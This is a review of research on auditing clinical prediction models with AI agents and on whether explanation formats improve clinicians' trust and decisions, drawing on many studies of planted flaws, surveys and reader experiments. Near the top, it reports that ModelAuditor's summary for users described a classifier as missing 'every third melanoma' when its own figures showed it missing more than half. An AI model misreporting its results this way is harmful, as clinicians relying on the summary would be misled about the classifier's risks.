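Language models can now run much of the search. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) introduces ModelAuditor, which asks users where they plan to use an image model, chooses suitable measures, and tests the model on images with altered brightness, zoom or compression. An audit takes less than ten minutes and costs under 50 cents. In an audit of a melanoma classifier, modest changes in brightness lowered the share of melanomas detected from 59% to 47%. The classifier's AUROC later fell by more than 15% on a different set of skin photographs.

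The new photographs differed in lighting, cropping and background, so the fall in performance doesn't confirm that lighting was to blame. Someone also has to check ModelAuditor's text against its own numbers. In its summary for users, it described the classifier as missing "every third melanoma", although a detection rate of 0.47 means that the classifier misses more than half.

The clearest measurement of success comes from Liu and Yang's *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (November 2026). They trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. The models used 25 named inputs, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient was drowsy. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each model, which gave them 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

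They planted three kinds of flaw in the model's log-odds, the score it converts to a probability. The first lowered the score by 1 for a subgroup, such as women with a particular loss of vision. This lowers a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. The second reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third added a sudden step of 1 up or down at some age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

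OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which were flawed. It could submit invented patients and see the model's predictions, but not its internals. A typical run took 16 minutes. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the same model, whose reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any planted reversal. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the success rate is better counted by model, as 23 of 24, with an uncertainty range of 80% to 99%.

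A script that the researchers wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script, because they knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show whether the model would find a kind that its prompt didn't mention. A script may well be the better choice for a hospital that knows what it is looking for.

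GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. The researchers had decided in advance that, to pass their check, a subgroup effect or step had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25, enough to move a risk from 50% to 56%. Of the 1,089 reports that could be checked, 655 (60%) failed. In a later analysis, 412 of the 655 described something that was in the model but too small to pass, and 409 of these were steps. Two of the four kinds of model predict in steps by design, so they contain many small ones. Another 164 reports, or 15% of those checkable, described something that the researchers could not find in the model.

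### What a reviewer has to read

Dividing these figures by the 96 runs gives the length of an average list:

| Result of the check | Reports | Per run |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 4.5 |
| In the model, but too small | 412 | 4.3 |
| True for some patients only | 79 | 0.8 |
| Not found | 164 | 1.7 |
| Not checkable | 43 | 0.4 |
| All | 1,132 | 11.8 |

Suppose a reviewer needs 15 minutes per report. The average list then takes about three hours. If a program runs the checks first and passes on only the reports that succeed or that it can't check, five remain, which take an hour and a quarter. The type of model makes an even larger difference. Neural networks produced 4.1 reports per run, about an hour's work, while one of the step-based types produced 22.5, more than five and a half hours' work.

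The order of the list also helps, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. However, three-quarters of the models in this test had a planted flaw, and real models may have such large flaws much less often. If only 10 of 100 models had one, a reviewer who read only the first item for each model would find about 9 of those flaws. The reviewer would also have a first item to read for about 79 of the 90 clean models, since 21 of the 24 runs on clean models listed at least one problem. That makes nearly 90 items to read to find 9 serious flaws. Some of the other items might still deserve attention, since the first item passed the check in 6 of the runs on clean models, but in 11 runs the problem listed first was not in the model at all.

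A report may describe the model accurately and still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models as unexpected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. An audit therefore needs new data as well as new queries to the model.

The stroke models were also much easier to test than an image model would be. Their inputs were columns in a table, so GPT-6 Astra could change a patient's age from 79 to 80 without changing anything else. To test whether an image model relies on a chest drain, an auditor has to edit the X-ray, which risks changing the lung as well. The auditor may first have to discover from a representation that the drain matters. The 96% success rate does not show how often an AI auditor would manage this.

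## Which formats do clinicians understand and prefer?

Few studies have participants search for planted flaws. Most show clinicians explanations and collect their opinions. These opinions help developers design a display that clinicians can read. They are harder to use as evidence about errors, partly because studies often don't separate understanding, preference, trust and the ability to act on an explanation.

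### What the questions measure

Studies nearly always measure understanding by self-report. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to rate the statement "I find the explanation intuitively understandable" from 1 to 6. A doctor can agree with this statement and still misread the model. The doctor in the sepsis example, who subtracted lactate's score from the patient's risk, might well have given the bar chart a 6. A stricter test would be to change one of the patient's values and ask the doctor what the model will now predict.

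Researchers measure preference by asking clinicians to choose between formats or comment on them. Their answers can depend as much on how an explanation is presented as on its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method, with members of the public and medical students as participants. They reported better comprehension and more trust with the other method, but this seemed to be mainly because they preferred text to charts.

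Studies usually measure trust by asking clinicians to rate how much an explanation increased their trust in a prediction. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) divides trust into the physician's rating of the reasoning and their intention to adopt the output. The intention is closer to behaviour than the rating is, but neither measure shows whether the output deserved trust.

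Actionability, the ability to act on an explanation, is also usually measured by a rating. Bergomi and colleagues asked whether the explanation helped clinicians make a proper decision about the case. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes other questionnaires on whether the explanation would help clinicians justify a decision to patients and colleagues. A persuasive explanation could help them do so even when the prediction is wrong.

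All four are mostly opinions, so behaviour has to be measured separately. In one intensive-care experiment, how useful doctors said an explanation was did not match how much it influenced them. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), an experiment with 28 clinicians, recorded diagnostic accuracy, agreement with the AI and time taken separately from ratings of trust and understandability.

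### Three explanations of the same alert

Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison of formats in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They studied a neural network that estimates whether a patient on a general ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 inputs, such as vital signs and blood tests, recorded repeatedly during the stay. Of the 62 nurses and physicians from two American university health systems who started the survey, 39 finished it: 21 nurses, 11 physicians in training, 6 attending physicians and one person who gave no role.

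Each participant reviewed five synthetic patients and saw three explanations of each alert, in random order:

- An attribution chart showed how much each measurement contributed at each time. In the paper's example, extra oxygen about 26 hours after admission stood out most.
- A counterfactual showed what would have to differ for the patient to leave the top 5% of risk, such as a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less extra oxygen and higher blood pressure.
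- A rule listed conditions that are enough for the alert, such as lactate above 1.4 and a heart rate above 92, along with fast breathing and extra oxygen. If they hold, changing other inputs is unlikely to cancel it.

Before seeing any explanation, participants ranked the five measurements they thought best indicated high risk. They could change the ranking after each explanation, so the researchers could measure the explanations' influence without relying on self-report. The ratings in the table run from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

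| Average for each explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Measurements re-ranked afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

(The statements are paraphrases.) Attribution came first in every row by a statistically significant margin, but the ratings differed by only about a fifth of a point. When participants rated each format in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer significant. Rules then scored 0.82 for being understandable, and attribution scored 0.85.

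The comparison also gave attribution a slight advantage, because its chart included every input that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule, as well as the five with the largest scores. Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main format, which seems reasonable for this kind of alert, though a different method of generating counterfactuals might have done better.

The written comments differed much more between formats. Fifteen of 24 comments on attribution were positive, compared with 4 of 23 on counterfactuals and 5 of 25 on rules. Yet 18 of the 39 participants wanted to see several formats together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals, the same number that included attribution. A developer who read only the comments might have dropped counterfactuals, which many of the same clinicians wanted as a supplement.

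They also wanted each format to be short. Thirty of the 39 preferred to see only the few most important inputs, and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions to a complete one. Short formats make an auditor's work harder because they would leave out a shortcut that ranks eighth in importance.

Physicians valued explanations more than nurses did. The physicians' average importance rating rose from 1.50 to 1.89 after they used the explanations, while the nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses' work follows set protocols more closely, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do next.

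Smaller studies have also found that clinicians like combinations of formats. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 health professionals in Bangladesh compared explanations of a pregnancy risk score and preferred rules with SHAP in 30 of 42 responses. They chose this combination least often for the high-risk case (8 of 14). For medical images, 33 physicians in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) gave the highest ratings for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability to a box around the finding plus a written report.

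### Hospital or home

Bergomi and colleagues compared understanding and actionability. Five emergency medicine clinicians and five infectious disease clinicians in Pavia, Italy, reviewed predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home. Each clinician saw ten of 50 real cases, so each case had two raters.

For each case they saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on each other. SHAP scored highest on both measures and the Bayesian network lowest. The SHAP chart and the decision tree explained the same prediction model, but the Bayesian network was itself a separate model, so the comparison was between models as well as formats.

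Clinicians who found an explanation easier to understand generally also found it easier to act on (a correlation above 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match). The only two exceptions were for the decision tree, where the correlation was 0.17 among emergency doctors and 0.27 among clinicians with less than ten years' experience. Combining both ratings into a single "quality" score would have hidden these exceptions.

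The preferred format also varied by specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP in 72% of their cases. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use. Clinicians often disagreed about the explanations even when they looked at the same patient. No pair of clinicians reached an agreement score of 0.4 for any format, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

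Half of the predictions were deliberately wrong, and the clinicians knew that some would be. They still agreed with the prediction in 86 of the 100 judgments. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%). The two clinicians who described themselves as sceptical about AI each agreed with 90% of the predictions they saw.

The study can't show that the explanations caused what looks like serious overreliance, because it had no group without explanations and clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three formats. A prediction counted as "wrong" when it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of these patients were probably borderline, so agreeing with a "wrong" prediction was not always a mistake. The order may also have mattered, because the five correct predictions always came before the five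 wrong ones.

Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each decision tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that the extra effort of reading a tree may encourage critical thinking, though these two clinicians agreed with 90% of the predictions.

### Ordering blood before surgery

A SHAP chart leaves the clinician to work out why a measurement matters. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether adding the clinical reasons makes a difference. Its 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the software's advice, and decided again. The advice was either a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with both SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each form covered six cases,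 and the researchers balanced the order.

Clinicians accepted advice with a clinical explanation more than advice in either of the other forms. Acceptance also correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability. Acceptance is better evidence here than a survey of preferences, because the clinicians committed to a decision before seeing the advice.

More acceptance is still not the same as better decisions. One common measure of acceptance is

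acceptance = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, the software advises 6 and explains why, and she then orders 5. Her acceptance of the advice is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 0.75. This score is the same whether the patient needed 6 units, in which case the explanation helped, or 2, in which case it led her to order 3 units too many.

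### Trust without an explanation on the screen

Explanations may increase trust partly because clinicians like knowing that an explanation is available. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate 16 written scenarios about clinical AI. The scenarios varied eight factors, including the system's stated accuracy, whether it was explainable, whether its interface was familiar and whether the team agreed about the system. Explainability had an estimated effect on trust of 0.63, compared with 0.10 for stated accuracy. A familiar interface (0.71) and team agreement (0.64) had slightly larger effects.

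Ríos-Díaz reports that signals about how a system works and how people use it made up 80.3% of the total effect, while accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis made up the rest. That contrast is a little inflated because the first group had five signals and the second had three, but the average effect per signal was still about 2.4 times as large in the first group. The size of each effect also depends on how much the options differed in the scenarios. A choice between 90% and 92% accuracy would matter less to most people than a choice between 60% and 95%.

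Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that trust is a sign of quality. If clinicians respond this way to real products, a vendor could gain more trust by adding an explanation panel than by making the model more accurate, whether or not the panel is faithful to the model.

### What clinicians ask for in interviews

Interviews let clinicians ask for something that isn't on the researcher's list of formats. The clinicians in the Dutch interviews that Mingels and Penders reanalysed preferred practical guidance to technical detail, and their needs varied with their role and clinical setting. They also tried systems out and learned from experience when to use them. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) found similar priorities in workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, where participants ranked human oversight and intelligibility above technical disclosures. Of the 29 people who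 answered its first questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important or very important.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but most found the chart intuitive after a short explanation. Some also wanted to see the normal range beside each measurement, which is easy to add.

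The reasons for liking a format are more of a problem, because some clinicians prefer explanations that agree with what they already think. One clinician in that study praised SHAP because the top-ranked blood test "matches what I would have guessed at first glance". In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor preferred one method because it fitted the doctor's own "ground truth". Mingels and Penders found that clinicians valued new insights from AI, but an explanation that confirms the reader's first guess doesn't offer any.

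Clinicians may agree with a diagnosis but still not want to use the explanation given for it. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), nearly all the experts agreed with the diagnosis of focal epilepsy, but most said they wouldn't use a similar explanation with a colleague.

Patients may prefer different formats from clinicians. The news report *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study using clinical scenarios in which physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations. That makes some sense, since it is natural for a patient to ask what would have to be different. A hospital that shows patients and doctors the same screen can't assume that one format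 will suit both.

### Would the preferred format expose an error?

Clinicians may prefer an explanation format that hides a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose a deterioration model rates patients as high risk when nurses check their blood pressure every 15 minutes. Frequent checks predict transfer to intensive care because staff are already worried. One format lists the number of checks first, and another shows only heart rate and lactate. Clinicians would probably prefer the second because it looks medically sound, but only the first would show them that the prediction depends on their own concern.

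Many surveys in effect favor formats that hide a model's errors. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff rated whether explanations of 18 images matched their own reasoning, and on average they agreed at least somewhat with 96.9% of them, which is a measure of plausibility. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists said a SHAP-based report increased their trust, and treats this as strong validation of the method. The result would validate the method only if their trust fell when the model was wrong.

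Clinicians may also skip explanations when an error is hardest to notice. One participant in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study in HIV care, would open an explanation only if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the clinician and the model make the same mistake, perhaps because the same cue misled both, the clinician won't open the explanation.

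None of the main studies here asked clinicians to find a fault in a model. Brown and colleagues used only patients whom an expert had confirmed as looking high-risk, so they could not test whether any format helped clinicians spot false alarms. Bergomi and colleagues included wrong predictions but asked clinicians only whether they agreed. Wagner and Schlippe also tested false diagnoses and found that half of the physicians trusted them. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten physicians about where they expected errors from a medical AI system. The answers could help an auditor decide where to look, but they don't show whether physicians can find those errors.

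The closest example in medicine is the skin cancer audit by DeGrave and colleagues, in which two dermatologists compared altered images. The audit used one format, so it doesn't show whether another would have worked better. A direct comparison would assign clinicians different formats, give them a mix of sound and flawed models, and count both the flaws they found and the sound models they wrongly judged to be flawed.

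## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Clinicians may like an explanation without making better decisions with it. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with AI advice and an explanation against decisions made with the same advice alone. Many studies instead compare explained advice with no AI at all. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 study of lung cancer, 20 physicians judged ten patients each, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP scores. Their accuracy at predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%. Because the physicians received the predictions and SHAP scores together, the study cannot show which of them helped.

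The total effect has two parts:

explained advice − no AI = (plain advice − no AI) + (explained advice − plain advice)

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, measured the effect of an AI's recommendations separately from the effect of its explanations. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, and the researchers compared the doses with those of three specialists. The average error was 1.14 units with no AI, 1.01 with a recommended dose, and 0.89 with a recommended dose and an explanation. The total improvement of 0.25 units was statistically significant, but the explanation accounted for 0.12 units of it, which was not significant on its own.

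Even the right comparison can mislead, because an explanation may affect the use of good and bad advice differently. If p is the share of advice that is right, a is the clinicians' accuracy when it is right, and r is their accuracy when it is wrong, then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

Suppose an explanation makes doctors more willing to follow any advice, so a rises from 85% to 90% and r falls from 40% to 20%. Their overall accuracy goes up from 80.5% to 83% if the advice is right 90% of the time, but drops from 67% to 62% if the advice is right 60% of the time. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation, even if it affected doctors in the same way, because the advice was more accurate in one study than in the other.

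### Drug doses in intensive care

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave each of 86 intensive-care doctors 16 computer-based cases of patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each doctor's cases were split among four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI recommendation, and an AI recommendation with a simple display of which inputs mattered most.

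The researchers measured how far the doses moved from those that doctors chose for the same patients without extra information. Fluid doses moved by an average of 90 ml an hour with the plain recommendation and 85 ml with the explained one. Vasopressor doses moved by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both conditions. Seeing other doctors' doses had a slightly smaller effect, which was not significant. Doctors took about the same time per patient with the explanation (83 seconds) as without extra information.

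Afterwards, doctors rated the explanations only about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely that doctor followed the explained recommendations.

Nagendran and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the lack of an effect. The plain recommendation may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the display may have been too basic to persuade them. Several doctors also commented that the inputs ranked highest in the display made little physiological sense. Because experts don't agree on the best doses in sepsis, the study measured how much the advice changed doctors' doses and couldn't show whether any of the new doses were better.

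### Arrows and example X-rays

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave eight chest X-rays to 223 physicians in the United States and Canada, of whom 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written findings and a diagnosis, and half also had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The advice was labeled as coming from an AI system for some participants and from an experienced radiologist for others.

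A radiologist had in fact written all the advice, and it was all correct, so the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the participant agreed with the advice. On the six X-rays they could analyse, arrows raised accuracy by a significant 5.7 percentage points among non-radiologists and by a non-significant 3.4 points among radiologists. Radiologists had less room to improve, since they reached 94.6% accuracy with arrows and the AI label.

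All the advice in the study was correct, so p in the formula was 1 and the study could measure only a. A doctor who agreed with everything without looking at an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see the disease or made the advice more persuasive, and the results are consistent with either explanation. Gaube and colleagues deliberately used correct advice to test an ideal case, and they say further research is needed on how doctors respond to wrong advice that comes with an explanation.

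The evidence about AI is also weaker than the headline result. In the study's regression, arrows multiplied the odds of agreement by 2.30 when the advice carried the radiologist's name and by about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) when it carried the AI label. This difference could be due to chance, but most of the measured benefit came from advice that doctors attributed to a colleague. The arrows were also better than what most software can produce, because a radiologist placed them. The heat maps that Saporta and colleagues tested were much less accurate at locating findings.

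Solomon and colleagues used a real model's output, including its mistakes, and selected images so that the model was right about two-thirds of the time. Their 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays: three with no AI, three with a predicted diagnosis, three with the prediction and an optional heat map, and three with the prediction and four confirmed examples of the predicted disease. The researchers call the last format two-factor retrieval and intend doctors to compare the examples with the patient's X-ray before accepting the prediction.

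| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% | 38% |
| Prediction only | 64% | 27% | 52% |
| Prediction and heat map | 65% | 25% | 52% |
| Prediction and examples | 69% | 27% | 55% |

The last column applies the formula with p = 2/3. The paper gives 70% as the overall accuracy with examples, but this matches its figure for cases where the AI was right. Accuracy was about 3 points higher with examples than with the plain prediction, and heat maps did not improve it. Even the 5-point difference for correct predictions is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% ranges are 57% to 81% with examples and 51% to 76% without.

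Solomon and colleagues also report that when physicians had little confidence in their diagnosis, they were right about 30% of the time with examples, 15% with the prediction alone and 10% with a heat map. That would be useful if it held up, because unsure physicians need help most. But each physician saw only three X-rays in each format, and only a fraction of their answers were low-confidence. The format could also affect physicians' confidence, so those who were unsure in one format may have been facing different cases from those who were unsure in another.

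### Explanations in dermatologists' terms

Two studies of skin cancer tested explanations that name the features dermatologists look for. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a concept bottleneck with a fixed final rule. The system predicts features such as thick branching lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. It names each feature and outlines the relevant area of the image.

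The study had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists. They judged whether each of 15 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, first without AI, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. At least two weeks passed between phases. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that a participant got right. It rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the diagnosis alone and 73.2% with the explanation added. The increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. With the explanation, 52 participants improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

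Explanations raised participants' confidence and trust much more than their accuracy. Confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and trust in the system by about 18%. Participants also agreed with the system slightly more often (79.5% with explanations, 77.1% without). Some of the extra agreement seems to have been with wrong predictions, which they accepted in 67.9% of cases with explanations and 63.0% without, though that rise could be due to chance.

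*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, found a small benefit from explanations. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each while the researchers tracked their eyes. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with AI support but no explanations and 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant difference of 2.8 points. One image out of 16 is worth 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half an image per dermatologist. Among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device instead of a webcam, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant.

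Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why explanations helped more this time. Participants only had to make a diagnosis, whereas in 2024 they also rated their confidence and trust. The new classifier was more accurate (86.5% versus 81%), and the software showed only the explanation the model was most confident about. These are plausible, but the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points are close enough that the two results may be consistent.

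A more serious problem is that both studies showed every participant the plain advice first and the explained advice later, on the same images in the same order. Any gain from practice or from remembering a difficult lesion would therefore look like a benefit of the explanations. The researchers cite evidence that doctors remember medical images poorly, and they did not tell participants that the images were repeated. Starting half the participants with explanations would have dealt with the problem, and because the effect was only 2.8 points, doing so could have changed the conclusion.

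The eye tracking showed that dermatologists fixed their gaze on a point more often when they disagreed with the AI than when they agreed, both with plain advice (19.6 times against 14.2) and with explanations (22.7 against 16.7). So dermatologists do seem to look harder at disputed cases, with or without explanations.

### Confidence scores and insulin doses

Some displays show clinicians both the model's prediction and its confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 28 health professionals diagnosed breast cancer with different levels of explanation. High confidence scores increased trust but also overreliance, and accuracy fell. Low scores reduced trust and agreement and slowed participants down. Some explanation features increased stress.

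The experiment tracked the same people as conditions changed, a design called an interrupted time series. Without a parallel group, practice or tiredness can look like an effect of the display. Confidence scores had much less influence in the 2024 skin study, where the software labelled its evidence for a feature as strong or weak. Average trust was 6.95 out of 10 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Some doctors may ignore a number they can't check against the patient, and others may follow it, depending on how the screen presents it.

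The insulin study tested explanations that clinicians could check. Its software listed the ten most important inputs and combinations of inputs behind each dose, whereas an ordinary SHAP chart splits combinations up. Less experienced clinicians became significantly more accurate over the whole sequence from no AI to explained advice, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Confidence rose in both groups. Each group had four clinicians, so one unusual person could account for much of the difference.

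He and colleagues also tested false explanations. In ten cases, they kept the recommended dose but shuffled which effects the explanation assigned to which inputs. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians read the explanations and weren't simply reassured by their presence. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the decline may have been a justified loss of confidence.

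The developers added rules that steered the genuine explanations towards accepted medical knowledge, and the overlap between the ten listed items and the factors that specialists chose rose from 59% to 81%. The rules made the explanations more plausible without changing the dosing model, but the study did not show that they made the explanations more faithful to it.

### GPT-4's advice to 101 radiologists

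*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, reports the largest gain from an explanation. In the experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed the same 20 patients, making 2,020 assessments in total. They saw a short description and one or two CT or MRI images of each patient, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The cases came from a public quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

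The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to four groups. One group had no AI, and the other three each received advice from GPT-4 in a different format: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis. The short answer sometimes included a brief reason.

| | No AI | Short answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
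| Radiologists | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Average length of advice, in words | – | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | – | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI, in points | – | +5.0 | +2.5 | +12.2 |
| Correct advice followed | – | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong advice followed | – | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and cases where it was not. For the five diagnoses, the last two rows refer to GPT-4's first choice.)

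Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points and the five-diagnosis group by 9.7. The 7.2-point difference is the best estimate of the explanation's effect, but the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true effect could be close to zero.

The groups also received different advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers, and it was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. Each case counts for 5 percentage points of accuracy. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, and would all have missed the extra case otherwise, that one correct answer adds 4.5 points. The real contribution is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have got the case right anyway, but it could still be a large part of the 7.2-point difference.

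Spitzer and colleagues accounted for differences in the correctness of GPT-4's advice in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether its diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the short answer. The researchers also looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with short answers and 95.8% with five diagnoses, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. Judging by the percentages, there were only eight such cases, too few to rule out a moderate effect. But the five-diagnosis format, which did worst overall, had the highest accuracy in these cases.

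After adjustment for differences between the radiologists, such as their experience, the result is less clear than the paper suggests. The step-by-step group's lead over no AI grew to 15.1 points. The paper reports that it led the short-answer group by 7.0 points and the five-diagnosis group by 3.9, neither of them significant, which would mean the differences between formats weakened. But those figures would also put the five-diagnosis group 11.2 points ahead of no AI, up from 2.5 before the adjustment, which is hard to believe. The 7.0 and 3.9 look more like the short-answer and five-diagnosis groups' leads over no AI. If so, the step-by-step group still led the short-answer group by about 8 points.

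Another adjustment, for the time radiologists took and the length of the advice and answers, cut the advantage of step-by-step explanations over the short answer to 2.5 points. This adjustment may be too strict, since such explanations are bound to be longer. Still, some of the benefit may have come from radiologists spending longer on each case.

The paper concludes that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct GPT-4's errors. Its own figures support that only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step explanation (30%) as with a short answer (25% to 31%). What increased was their acceptance of correct advice. They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained an error (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%), which is hard to reconcile with careful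 checking of the reasoning. (Whether the text described how GPT-4 reached its answer is a separate matter.)

The list of five diagnoses is worrying because it resembles good medical practice. Radiologists who received it followed a wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have revealed the problem.

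The experiment took place in November 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024. Even so, the model alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, so accepting its advice more often would raise accuracy further, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to notice. These effect sizes are therefore unlikely to apply to current products.

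### Why the results differ

The table compares plain with explained advice in the studies that report suitable figures.

| Study | Clinicians and task | Advice that was right | Change when an explanation was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | 86 doctors, sepsis doses | No agreed answer | Fluid dose shifted by 85 ml an hour instead of 90 |
| Gaube and colleagues | 117 non-radiologists, chest X-rays | 100% | +5.7 points |
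| Gaube and colleagues | 106 radiologists, chest X-rays | 100% | +3.4 points, not significant |
| Solomon and colleagues | 69 physicians, chest X-rays | 67% | About 0 with heat maps, +3 with examples |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians, skin lesions | About 81% | +0.9 points, not significant |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | 76 dermatologists, skin lesions | About 87% | +2.8 points |
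| He and colleagues | 8 clinicians, insulin doses | Compared with specialists' doses | Error lower by 0.12 units, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 47 radiologists, CT and MRI | 75% plain, 80% explained | +7.2 points |

In studies that also had a group or phase without AI, the advice usually helped more than the explanation. In the 2024 skin study, plain advice added about 6 points and the explanation about 1 more. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, advice added about 14 points and the explanation about 3 more. The GPT-4 experiment is the exception, but it is also the only one in which the explained advice was itself better than the plain advice.

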